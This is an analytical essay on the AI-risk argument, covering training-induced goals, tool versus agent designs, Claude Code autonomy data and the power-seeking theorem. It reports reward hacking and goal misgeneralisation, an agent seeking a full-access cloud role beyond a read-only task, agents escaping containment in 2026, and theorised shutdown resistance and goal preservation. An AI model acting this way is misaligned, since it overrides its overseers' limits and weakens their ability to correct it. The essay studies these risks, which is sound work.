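Suppose a language model is learning to fix bugs by reinforcement learning. In each attempt, it takes 200 actions such as opening files, editing code and running tests, and a computer then gives it a score of 1 if the tests pass and 0 if they fail. In the simplest method, the procedure changes the model's weights θ by

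Δθ = α · (R − b) · Σ ∇ log π(a | s), summed over the actions in the attempt.

Here R is the score, b is the average score of recent attempts and α controls the size of the change. π(a | s) is the probability the model gave action a in situation s, and ∇ gives the direction in which to move the model's weights to raise that probability. If a quarter of attempts succeed, b is 0.25. The procedure makes every action in a successful attempt more likely, with the change scaled by 0.75, and every action in a failed attempt less likely, with the change scaled by 0.25.

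The formula does not specify how to fix a bug. A model that follows a fixed routine will fail when a file is missing or a test behaves oddly. The model will succeed more often when it checks its progress and tries something else if it gets stuck, so training strengthens that behaviour.

Reflexes could still handle many tasks. If each of twenty familiar obstacles has one right response, a system needs only twenty reflexes to handle all of the about one million combinations in which they can occur. Reflexes fail when an obstacle is new, or when the right response depends on what the user is trying to achieve. Both happen more often as tasks become longer and more varied, which gives an advantage to a system that represents the desired outcome and works out how to reach it. Bales and colleagues report Carlsmith's argument that goal pursuit might emerge in this way without anyone intending it.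 They also cite the engineer Eric Drexler, who thinks it is possible and advisable to build advanced AI without such goals.

### Why the learned goal may differ from the intended one

Training uses the score to change the system, but the system won't necessarily pursue the score or what its developers wanted the score to measure.

Developers sometimes reward the wrong thing. OpenAI trained a system to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The system learned to go round in a circle, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, because this earned more points than finishing the race. Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) describes this case and finds strong evidence for this kind of failure, with more than 70 examples in one collection.

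A system can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. The training formula gives equal credit to every action in a successful attempt, so it strengthens whatever regularly comes before success. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a 2022 experiment by Langosco and colleagues in which an agent earned rewards for opening chests with keys. Keys were scarce in training, so picking up every key was always useful. When the researchers put the agent where keys were plentiful, it kept collecting them and ignored the chests. In a similar experiment, an agent learned to pick up shields as protection against monsters, and kept picking them up where there were no monsters.

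The first agent may only have had a habit of going to the nearest key, like the rats that go on pressing a lever for worthless food, although people often say it acquired the goal of collecting keys. The experiment shows that training can leave a tendency the developers didn't intend. It is much weaker evidence that the tendency was a goal, meaning an outcome that the agent would find new ways to reach.

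Hadshar concluded in 2023 that examples of goal misgeneralisation were sparse, open to interpretation and not harmful in themselves. This could be because AI systems are not prone to the problem, or because they become prone to it only once they are more goal-directed.

Thorstad thinks broad training makes such mistakes less likely. A simple agent trained only on keys and chests may confuse the two, but a model trained on nearly all areas of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys is pointless. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, about this strategy, and the model rejected it as inefficient.

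However, a model's ability to describe the intended goal doesn't guarantee that this goal controls what it does. The language model that Arghal and colleagues tested in mazes sometimes fetched a key it had no use for. It did so much less often than an agent that collects every key, so Thorstad may be right about the trend.

Grace suggests that the gap between intended and learned goals could be too small to matter. Systems that learn to generate faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose, and a system that learned human values equally well might be fine. The comparison works best if the training examples cover the situations that matter, but nobody can collect examples of how a system should behave when it is more powerful than its overseers. A system that already had some other goal might also behave well during training to keep that goal, and more examples of good behaviour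 would not expose this.

### What imitation adds

Language models are first trained to predict human text, which does much less to encourage steering towards outcomes. The training procedure scores each predicted word immediately, and the next words come from the human document whatever the model predicted, so a prediction can't improve later scores by changing the text that follows.

Models can still pick up goal-directed behaviour from the people they imitate. Working out which moves would win helps a model predict the next move in a record of a grandmaster's game, and a model that can work out winning moves can also play. But the goal belongs to the person or character being imitated, so it changes with the text. The same model could write about a miser hoarding money in one story and a saint giving it away in the next.

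Reinforcement learning then starts from a model that can already imitate many kinds of goal pursuit and strengthens the ones that score well. This makes it easier to train an agent than it would be if the model had to learn planning from scratch. It also means the agent may inherit human inconsistencies, such as those in people's answers to Allais's problem.

### Whether models fail consistently or at random

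If training gave models firm goals of the wrong kind, we might expect them to fail in the same way again and again. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested how far this is true, in research for Anthropic's fellows programme. They gave models the same task many times and divided the errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the model's average result and the right one, and variance is how much the results scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It runs from 0, when a model gives the same wrong answer every time, to 1, when its failures are entirely random.

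The table applies their measure for programming tasks to a single automatic test in 30 attempts.

| Attempts that pass | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.1 |
| 15 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 27 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.9 |

The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of the open model Qwen3. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general-knowledge questions, questions about AI safety (such as how the model would feel about being disconnected) and 500 programming problems. Most results use at least 30 attempts per question or problem.

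On every kind of task, error-incoherence rose as the model reasoned longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts above the median length had much higher error-incoherence than those below it, even though they were about as accurate.

Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models failed less randomly than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions they tended to fail more randomly, but this trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

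The researchers conclude that advanced AI may cause something like industrial accidents, and is less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM objects that error-incoherence has little to do with incoherence in the ordinary sense. A broken model that always gives the same answer is perfectly coherent by this measure, while a superintelligence that almost never failed could score close to 1. The table shows the same problem. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so the model that passes 27 times out of 30 gets the highest score. (This doesn't explain the finding about length, because on the programming problems the longer attempts scored about as well as the shorter ones.)

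In replies to RobertM, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that they had overstated some of the implications. Sohl-Dickstein, the study's senior researcher, defended the main result, arguing that AI companies work hard to reduce total error but not to change how it divides into bias and variance, so it is worth asking what the remaining failures will look like. If a model's mistakes differ from one run to the next, its copies are less likely to work together towards the same bad goal.

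*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* offers a different explanation for why longer attempts give more varied answers. It suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible than a short one can. The extra variation would then come from the questions, whichever model was answering them.

A more important limitation for the training argument is that the study used tasks where the researchers thought the training objective was well specified, because measuring bias requires a known right answer. They warn that where the objective is poorly specified, consistent pursuit of the wrong one could come to dominate as models improve. The boat that went in circles was consistently pursuing the wrong objective. The study's models are also from 2025, and agents that now finish a day's programming must keep their errors from accumulating over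 far more steps.

In October and November 2026, researchers also reported cases of models reasoning about how training would shape their goals. A model that acts on such reasoning is choosing its actions to bring about an outcome beyond the current task, which habit alone would not explain. But a few cases can't show how often this happens, or whether the model has the same goal each time.

### The kind of goal each argument supports

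The coherence argument gives some reason to expect systems that already care about outcomes, and can change how they pursue them, to become more like utility maximisers. This is especially so where mistakes cause large losses and rivals exploit them. Because the argument assumes that a system already cares about outcomes, it gives no reason to expect that a system will care about them in the first place.

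The training argument can fill that gap, but it most directly supports the flexible pursuit of an assigned task. A model may have to fix a program in one training task and prove a theorem in the next, so a permanent attachment to that program would not help it. In all of these tasks, the model does well by following its instructions and by getting a high score. If training produces a lasting goal, it will probably resemble one of these two, which conflict whenever a model can score well by cheating.

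Neither argument shows that a system will pursue one goal at the expense of everything else. But the difference between an assigned goal and a lasting one matters less as assignments get longer. A model that books a train ticket has its goal for a few minutes, but one that runs a year-long project has to keep the same goal for a year, through many situations its developers never tested.

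## Whether superintelligence would act on its own or serve as a tool

A system could keep the same goal for a year and still ask a person before every action. Step six of the argument is that superintelligent systems will instead act autonomously. For more than a decade, researchers have proposed designs that would combine very high ability with little or no autonomy. The step therefore depends on whether such designs would work and whether people would choose them over agents.

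### Oracles, tools and services

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom discusses oracles, which only answer questions. An oracle may have a goal, such as answering correctly, but it can affect the world only through its answers. Gwern notes in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that Bostrom saw two advantages in oracles. They are easy to confine, and people can check some of their answers with little effort. For example, a school timetable that meets a thousand constraints may be very hard to find, but a computer can check it in seconds. Nobody has a similar check for advice on economic policy.

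Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in the early 2010s for tool AI, a system that advises people and leaves them to act. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and shows the best one, which the driver can ignore. He said that a tool and an agent both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, but the tool then explains the result to a person, while the agent carries out the action. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect a tool to deceive anyone, because it is not instructed to bring the outcome about.

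Gwern reports the researcher Stuart Armstrong's objection that the explanation might leave out a drawback people would care about. This could happen without any deception, because a summary has to omit most of a plan's effects. For example, a plan for cutting hospital waiting times might work mainly by discouraging sick people from making appointments, and the summary might not mention this.

Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) proposed getting high ability from a large collection of AI services. Each service would do a bounded job, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, with a limited budget and a deadline. Some services would do AI research, so the collection could improve quickly and eventually cover any task, including developing new services. To build a hospital, people could get a design from one service, have competing services check it for faults, and decide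 for themselves whether to use it. The collection would be superintelligent, but no single part would need lasting goals or much power to act.

Drexler did not claim that this removes the danger from agents. The forum post *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes Drexler as assuming that such concerns are important. It also points out that anyone who can assemble a safe agent from tools can probably assemble a misaligned one the same way.

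Developers could also let a system act but limit how far ahead it looks. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose a factory agent earns 1 unit a day and can give up today's earnings to buy a machine that doubles all its later earnings. Its discounted total is 1/(1 − γ) without the machine and 2γ/(1 − γ) with it, so buying the machine gives a larger total only if γ is above 0.5. An agent with a lower γ would never buy the machine, so it would have less reason to accumulate resources.

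Genewein and colleagues think such "myopic" systems could avoid the drive for resources and self-preservation, at least to some degree. But many useful projects require giving something up now for a later gain. A myopic system will carry out such projects only if someone rewards it for each step that looks promising, and that person must be able to judge the steps.

### Scientist AI

The most detailed current proposal is Scientist AI, from a group led by Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) introduced it as a system that proposes explanations for what it observes and gives the probabilities of answers to questions. It would have no lasting goals or awareness of its own situation, though the paper acknowledges that it might acquire some properties of an agent by accident or because somebody modified it.

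In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) describe how Scientist AI should be trained. They think ordinary language models may pick up human drives, such as self-preservation, by imitating what people write. Training on users' approval then rewards answers for their effects on people. Scientist AI is meant to avoid both problems.

The training data would separate facts from claims to keep the model from learning to imitate people. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of a company that states on a certain date that its product is safe. The data record as fact only that the company made the statement, and the model has to estimate from all the evidence whether the product is safe. It therefore learns to explain why people say things.

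Training would use a fixed dataset and would never favour a version of the model because of what happened after someone used its predictions. Bengio and colleagues call this consequence-invariance. Separate code that people can inspect would take any necessary actions. For example, if an agent proposed installing a software patch, the model would estimate the chance of specified harms, and the code would block the patch if its risk exceeded the risk of doing nothing by too much.

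Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous model. They count a model as dangerous if, despite this check, its chance of causing a specified harm would be above a set threshold:

P(dangerous) ≤ C · R.

At each level of training error, some share of all the possible models with about that error is dangerous. R is the largest of these shares, and C is the most that training could multiply such a share by. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous model would be at most one in a million.

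How reassuring the theorem is depends on the values of C and R, which nobody has measured. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a serious plot would need the model to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions. If a plot had 20 steps and a model had an independent 10% chance of missing each one, it would miss all 20 only once in 10²⁰ times. But errors may not be independent, since one error about a chemical could lead a model to approve every step of a plan that used it. Bengio and colleagues exclude mistakes of this kind, as well as deliberate misuse and the safety of any agent built around the model.

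The proposal is also far from a finished system. The paper lists requirements for the method that separates facts from claims, but doesn't give a complete algorithm. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, another forum post, expresses doubt that the method will work and predicts that, if it did, the result would have the same alignment failures as agentic AI.

Funding is less of an obstacle than it was. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in 2025 with $40 million from donors to build Scientist AI. In September, LawZero (2026) announced that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that watches other companies' AI systems. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the organization's researchers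 are already working on agentic extensions. So even the leading project for non-agentic AI expects people to use agents and is partly trying to make them safer.

### Predictions that change what they predict

A system that only makes predictions could still have a reason to influence the world. Suppose everyone with money in a bank reads an AI's forecast of whether the bank will fail. If the AI publishes a 10% chance, people stay calm and the chance really is 10%. If it publishes 99%, they rush to withdraw their money and the chance really is 99%. Both forecasts are accurate, but their expected Brier penalties are different:

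- calm: 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.09
- panic: 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099

If training rewarded an AI for the accuracy of its published forecasts about a bank, the AI would score higher by causing a panic that made the bank fail, because that outcome would be easier to predict.

Genewein and colleagues warn that even an oracle whose only goal is to reduce its future errors would have an incentive to control events. It could also manipulate users into asking questions with more predictable answers. They regard an oracle that keeps talking to people as an agent that acts only through text.

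Scientist AI's training is meant to remove this incentive. The model estimates what would happen if the outer code published each forecast, but training never rewards it for the actual outcome. When several forecasts would each come true if published, the outer code chooses between them using a rule that people wrote and can inspect. In the bank example, the rule could be to choose the less harmful forecast.

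This seems to be a good answer to the bank problem, and ordinary language models also begin by predicting fixed text that their predictions can't change. But Bengio and colleagues rule out even choosing between two versions of the model by comparing how accurate their forecasts were after release. Most companies would find that rule hard to keep, because they normally measure how a product performs and develop the version that does best. Such selection is much weaker than training, which adjusts a model many thousands of times, but over enough versions it could still favour models that influence their users.

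### Why tools might turn into agents

A tool is also easy to convert into an agent, since the two differ only in what happens after the calculation. The introductory site AISafety.info points out that anyone with a good planning tool can put it in a loop that repeatedly asks for the next action towards a goal and carries it out. The tool might even recommend this setup. *Tools want to become agents* argues that the best plan for reaching a goal makes good use of the owner's resources, the most effective of which may be the AI itself.

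People have a reason to build the loop because waiting for approval takes time. Suppose a task has 200 steps, the system needs 10 seconds for each, and a person takes 20 seconds to read and approve each one. The task takes 100 minutes with approvals and about 33 minutes without them. If a better system needs only one second per step, the task takes 70 minutes with approvals and a little over three without them. Approvals make the task 21 times as long for the faster system, compared with three times as long for the slower one.

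Gwern uses Amdahl's law to argue that human supervision limits how fast an AI system can work. If a human supervisor causes half the delay in a share-trading system, no improvement to the rest can make the system more than twice as fast. Gwern adds that customers usually want the result rather than advice, just as a traveller would rather arrive than have good directions.

Gwern's more original claim is that agents are also better at learning, because they can choose what to learn from. Suppose a chemist has 1,024 doses of a drug and wants to find the lowest one that works. A system that picks its own tests can try the middle dose, discard half the range and repeat, so it needs only 10 tests. A system that learns from randomly chosen tests needs about 1,500 on average, because it can't confirm the answer until it has happened to test both the right dose and the one just below it. Gwern gives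 many other examples, from medical trials that stop early to neural networks that select which part of an image to process further.

Gwern also offers a short proof that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool. An agent can always match the tool by only answering questions, and it can do better whenever acting helps. He notes that this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useful.

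These arguments establish less autonomy than the danger argument needs. A system that selects which drug doses to test doesn't have to run the tests, and a chemist could approve each one. A network that concentrates on part of an image is choosing only in a very weak sense. Much of the knowledge in today's models also came from predicting fixed text, which involves no choice of action. Gwern's proof compares the best possible systems, so it doesn't show whether an agent's benefits to a buyer outweigh its extra risks. His economic argument is stronger because it applies even when agents and tools are equally intelligent.

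Competition could make the economic pressure hard to resist. A hospital that preferred slow, supervised AI could keep using it, but a trading firm that did so might go out of business. Genewein and colleagues describe a similar process between states. States that adopt technologies that increase their power tend to survive and expand, whether or not the technologies are good for people. Gwern accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters could slow the move to agents. AISafety.info notes that some people may build agents for non-commercial reasons.

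Genewein and colleagues argue that AGI doesn't have to be "agentic" in theory, since a system could be superhuman at answering questions without pursuing goals of its own. But human feedback is slow and expensive, both in training and in use, so they expect the most influential systems to be fully autonomous agents.

### How much autonomy people have granted

The past two years provide a test of this prediction. In 2023 most people used language models by typing a question and reading the answer. By early 2025, OpenAI's Operator could click and type in a web browser, and Anthropic's Claude could operate a computer. Programmers adopted agents fastest. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used data from millions of interactions to examine how programmers and other customers use agents.

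In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude worked for a median of about 45 seconds before stopping. But the longest runs grew quickly. The 99.9th percentile of run length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat.

New users let Claude Code run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it 750 times did so in more than 40%, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of runs compared with 5% for new users. The experienced users seem to have switched from approving every step to watching the work and stepping in when it went wrong.

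Anthropic argues that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had an even chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That comparison is weak, as Anthropic partly acknowledges, because a model may do five hours of human work in minutes. The stronger evidence is that the longest runs grew smoothly, with no jumps when new models came out. If ability alone determined how long agents ran, each better model should have produced a jump.

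Anthropic also looked at agents that customers run through its general developer service, where programming made up nearly half of all actions. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of the actions and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude classified the actions, and it often couldn't distinguish real ones from tests.

By the summer, user approval was no longer the default in Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14 an automatic check would review each action for most individual and team customers. The check blocks actions that look destructive or irreversible, and after three blocks in a row Claude Code goes back to asking the user. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its other Claude apps. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now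 works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default.

Anthropic made the change mainly because users had come to approve requests by reflex. They approved 97% of requests to carry out an action, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the permission checks switched off. A high approval rate could just mean that nearly all the actions were harmless, so Anthropic tested this by having 1,053 paid testers do coding work and replacing one permission request with a clearly dangerous command.

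| | Dangerous commands blocked |
|---|---|
| Human testers | 143 (13.6%) |
| Automatic check | 937 (89%) |
| Either one | 943 (89.6%) |

The testers blocked only six commands that the automatic check would have allowed, so adding a person improved the check by about half a percentage point. Testers also got worse during a session, blocking about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

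The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also benefits when customers let its agents run for longer. The programmer Simon Willison thinks automatic checks are better than constant requests for approval, but he points out that the check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands and asks for more independent testing (Willison, 2026).

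These results support Gwern's economic argument more strongly than most arguments about the future of AI are supported. Human approval became a bottleneck, people stopped doing it properly, and the company replaced it with an automatic check. But users still exercised judgement over what Claude should do, rejecting 39% of the plans it presented before starting work. The automatic check is also a kind of tool, a classifier with one narrow job, which is close to the role that LawZero plans for Scientist AI.

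### Granted autonomy and taken autonomy

People granted all of this autonomy and can take it back. A Claude Code user can return to approving every action by pressing two keys, and an administrator can turn auto mode off for a whole company. Autonomy is much more dangerous if a system takes it without permission, for instance by giving itself access to accounts or disabling the check on its actions.

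Common scales of autonomy don't capture this difference. *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) uses one with three levels: achieving objectives that people set, adapting to changes in the surroundings, and developing its own objectives. A laboratory could give an AI the highest level by asking it to choose its own research questions, and could cancel the project a week later. A system at the lowest level could take autonomy by bypassing a permission check to finish its assigned job.

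Real agents have begun to do things like this. An Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and Claude tried to use a role with full control of the company's cloud account. An automatic check stopped it. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* describes more serious incidents in 2026, in which agents escaped from the environments meant to contain them.

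If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't AIs just tools?* argues from such behaviour that developers can't have docile tools just because they want them, since training AI to be more effective also makes it more driven. If that is right, the only choice is whether to build very capable AI at all. The claim goes beyond the evidence so far. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, so an effective agent can also limit its own autonomy. (Anthropic trains it to do this, and can't be sure that it stops at the right moments.)

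For the systems of 2026, autonomy looks largely like a choice that people make under pressure. The same model can answer questions, ask before each action or work alone for an hour, depending on its settings. The pressure is strong and mostly toward agents, and one company can't relieve it by choosing tools, because its competitors can still choose agents. Step six is therefore likely to hold for at least some superintelligent systems unless governments or companies agree to prevent it, but it doesn't follow from high intelligence alone.

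The choice also becomes harder to reverse as people depend on it more. Suppose a company has 1,000 agents, each taking an action every 10 seconds. If each approval takes 20 seconds, the company would need 2,000 people working at all times to go back to approving every action. It could switch the agents off instead, but if it no longer employed anyone who could do their work, it might hesitate even when something seemed wrong.

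## Why goal-directed systems might seek power

Step seven of the argument requires explaining why uncontrolled systems would seek power. Most defenders base their explanation on two theses that Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (a goal that a system pursues for its own sake). The instrumental convergence thesis is that certain means, such as survival and resources, help with most final goals, so systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same means.

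### Whether intelligence limits goals

Bostrom's best-known illustration of orthogonality is a superintelligence whose only final goal, a deliberately silly one, is to make as many paperclips as possible. If intelligence is skill at reaching any goal, then a very intelligent system can still have a silly one. In losing chess, for example, a player wins by getting rid of all their pieces. A program could be equally strong at chess and losing chess, and its skill wouldn't determine which game it should play.

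The thesis is only that such combinations are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, argues that people defend this modest claim and then rely on a much stronger one, that a superintelligence would probably have alien or hostile goals. Bostrom pointed out that an artificial mind need not care about loyalty or reputation as members of a social species do. That is a good reply to anyone who thinks superintelligence guarantees kindness, but it doesn't show what goals a system would get from training on human writing and human approval.

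Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that even the modest thesis doesn't fit with the rest of the argument, because the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. A system that escapes human control needs general intelligence, which includes the ability to look beyond its task. The orthogonality thesis, they say, is about instrumental intelligence, which only finds means to a given goal. They imagine a superintelligence that has to win at Go. To be dangerous, it must realise that it could bribe its opponent, or that it can't win if somebody turns it off. But a system that can think about all this should also be able to think that some things matter more than winning at Go. If the two premises are about different kinds of intelligence, the conclusion doesn't follow from them. (Müller and Cannon don't infer that AI is safe, only that this argument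 fails to show that it is dangerous.)

The usual reply is that a system can think about a goal without being moved to change it. Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that the orthogonality thesis separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. The Go player could write an excellent essay on why Go is unimportant and keep playing, because giving up the goal would not help it win. On this reading, both premises can use the general sense of intelligence, and the argument is valid again.

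This reply assumes that a system changes its goals only when its existing goals give it a reason to. People seem to be counterexamples, since they reflect on what they want and sometimes change it. Dung answers that our final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and air, which nobody revises. Dung adds that AI systems may differ from us anyway because training fixes their goals independently of their reasoning. The first answer is only partly convincing, since hunger strikers override the drive for food, though perhaps only because they care about something else more.

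The philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig rejected the assumption in *Fully Autonomous AI* (2020). He used "autonomy" to mean the capacity to decide for oneself what to aim at, rather than just the ability to act without approval. Totschnig argued that a general AI could become autonomous in this sense, because its final goal might change as its understanding of the world developed. This is plausible for goals that depend on complicated concepts. For example, a system that aims to keep people healthy has to decide whether health includes happiness, and its answer may change as it learns more.

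If Totschnig is right, a system is less likely to make paperclips forever, but its revised goals wouldn't necessarily be better or safer. Developers who had carefully checked its original goals would also know less about what it would do later.

### Whether a superintelligence would have to be moral

Some philosophers think that intelligence would improve a system's goals. Dung discusses Peter Railton's hypothesis that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. Railton cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If the hypothesis is right, a superintelligence without moral sensitivity might be possible, but training would rarely produce one.

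Dung again replies that moral understanding doesn't bring moral motivation. This reply is less decisive here, because Railton's hypothesis is about how minds develop, and understanding and motivation could almost always develop together even if they are separate in principle. Dung's better evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where developers can train the same kind of system to excel at almost any objective, even a worthless one, as with the boat that went in circles collecting points. But these are mostly narrow skills, and Dung accepts that nobody knows whether developers could use equally arbitrary rewards to train a system in the full range of real-world abilities.

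A different argument, which Dung takes from Olle Häggström, starts from three claims in moral philosophy: there are objective moral truths, it is possible to know them, and anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is motivated to do it. The third claim is a strong form of moral internalism. Together, the claims seem to imply that a superintelligence would know what is right and be motivated to do it. In a 2020 survey of specialists in the foundations of ethics, 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths, and 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, compared with 45% for its rival.

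Dung shows that the argument rests on a misreading of internalism, which is a claim about what counts as a sincere moral judgement. Internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and feel no inclination to follow it, but they would say that the professor isn't making genuine moral judgements. Similarly, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then killed everyone to make paperclips, internalists would conclude that it hadn't really judged killing to be wrong. Internalism therefore doesn't rule out a superintelligence that gives correct answers to moral questions and still kills people.

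### The same means for different ends

Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous if its designers weren't careful. It would resist being turned off, because it couldn't win games while off, and it would try to acquire more computing power, because that would help it win. The computer scientist Stuart Russell made the same point about shutdown using a robot that fetches coffee, which it can't do once it has been turned off.

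Bostrom's list of such means includes preserving oneself and one's final goals, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology and acquiring resources. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, suggests that most or all of these are forms of power, meaning the ability to influence what happens. Carlsmith, whom Tarsney quotes, thinks power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition".

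Exceptions are easy to find. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of a system that only wants to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Inventing new technology or stockpiling resources would delay the milk, so the system has a reason not to do either. A system that wanted to be switched off would have no use for survival. Defenders can accept these cases because they claim only that these means are useful for most goals in most situations, but they then need to define "most".

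Goal preservation is the least intuitive item on the list. If somebody reprogrammed the paperclip maker to make staples, there would be fewer paperclips, so it has a reason to prevent the change. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, object that instrumental rationality requires a system to take the means to the goals it has, but not to keep those goals. Once a system drops a goal, they argue, it no longer has that goal, so it never fails to take the means to a goal it has.

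They may be right about what rationality requires, but we can predict that a system will resist changes to its desires without showing that rationality requires it to. When the paperclip maker decides whether to allow the change, it still wants paperclips and expects the change to produce fewer. Gallow finds that even a system with random desires is more likely to keep them than to change them. Suppose a system can choose between A and B with its present desires, or adopt new desires that would make it choose A. It may also care whether its desires have changed, so there are three possible results: A with the old desires, B with the old desires, and A with the new ones. If each is equally likely to be the one it currently likes best, it will keep its desires two-thirds of the time.

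### The power-seeking theorem

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned the idea into mathematics. A small example shows how their theorem works. A system can switch itself off now, or stay on and later choose one of three other end states, A, B or C. It will remain in whichever state it reaches, and it cares only about the reward there. If the four rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest one. The best state is therefore "off" with probability 1/4 and one of the other three with probability

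P(best is A, B or C) = 3/4.

The system in the example usually stays on because that is the only way to reach three of the four end states that might have the highest reward. It gets no separate reward for staying on. If staying on could lead to 99 end states instead of three, the system would stay on with 99% probability.

The theorem itself doesn't need random rewards. Any four different rewards, such as 10, 5, 3 and 0, can be assigned to the four states in 24 ways. The highest reward goes to "off" in six of them and to A, B or C in the other 18. Turner and colleagues proved in general that when one set of options contains a copy of another, at least as many assignments favour the larger set as favour the smaller one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the imbalance grows with the number of copies.

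Turner and colleagues define the power of a position as roughly the average reward a system could get from there by acting as well as possible, taken over many possible sets of rewards. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a system that can choose among k end states gets k/(k + 1) on average. A system that is off has only one end state and gets 1/2, while one that can still choose among three gets 3/4, so staying on gives a system more power in this sense.

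The same reasoning applies to games. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, Turner's plain-language account of the theorem, describes a position in noughts and crosses where one move leaves five possible final boards and each of five other moves ends the game immediately. If the final boards have random rewards and the player cares mainly about how the game ends, the move that continues the game is best half the time, and each of the others is best a tenth of the time.

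### What the theorem assumes

The theorem covers an idealised system that sees everything relevant about its situation, has a finite number of possible states and always acts optimally. The system in the example also has to care about the future. If staying on meant passing through a waiting state with its own random reward, a system that cared only about the next moment would compare that reward with the one for "off" and choose each half the time. The probability of staying on approaches 3/4 only as later rewards matter more to the system.

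Keeping options open isn't always best, even for such a system. In one of Turner's small environments, with a particular skew in the rewards, going straight to a dead end is optimal about 91% of the time. Turner also points out that people usually earn money to spend it, and a system that gained power would likewise normally use it up at some point in reaching its goal.

The result also depends on what we assign rewards to. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which a player has five possible first moves. Suppose that every move except climbing down a ladder were fatal. If we shuffled rewards among the five moves, most assignments would favour a fatal one, but if we shuffled them among all the screens the player could eventually reach, most would favour climbing down and surviving. Assigning rewards to screens is the better model of a system that cares about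 results, but the theorem doesn't establish whether a given system does.

Most importantly, developers choose rewards deliberately rather than by shuffling them. An engineer who wants a machine to turn itself off at midnight gives that outcome a high reward. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges that designers usually try to specify good rewards, but adds that it may be hard to find ones that don't encourage seeking power in bad ways.

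The theorem applies even less to trained systems, since they needn't pursue their reward or act optimally. In 2023 Turner, the theorem's main inventor, added a note to the plain-language account saying that it was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment", because it gave such an unrealistic picture of what rewards do.

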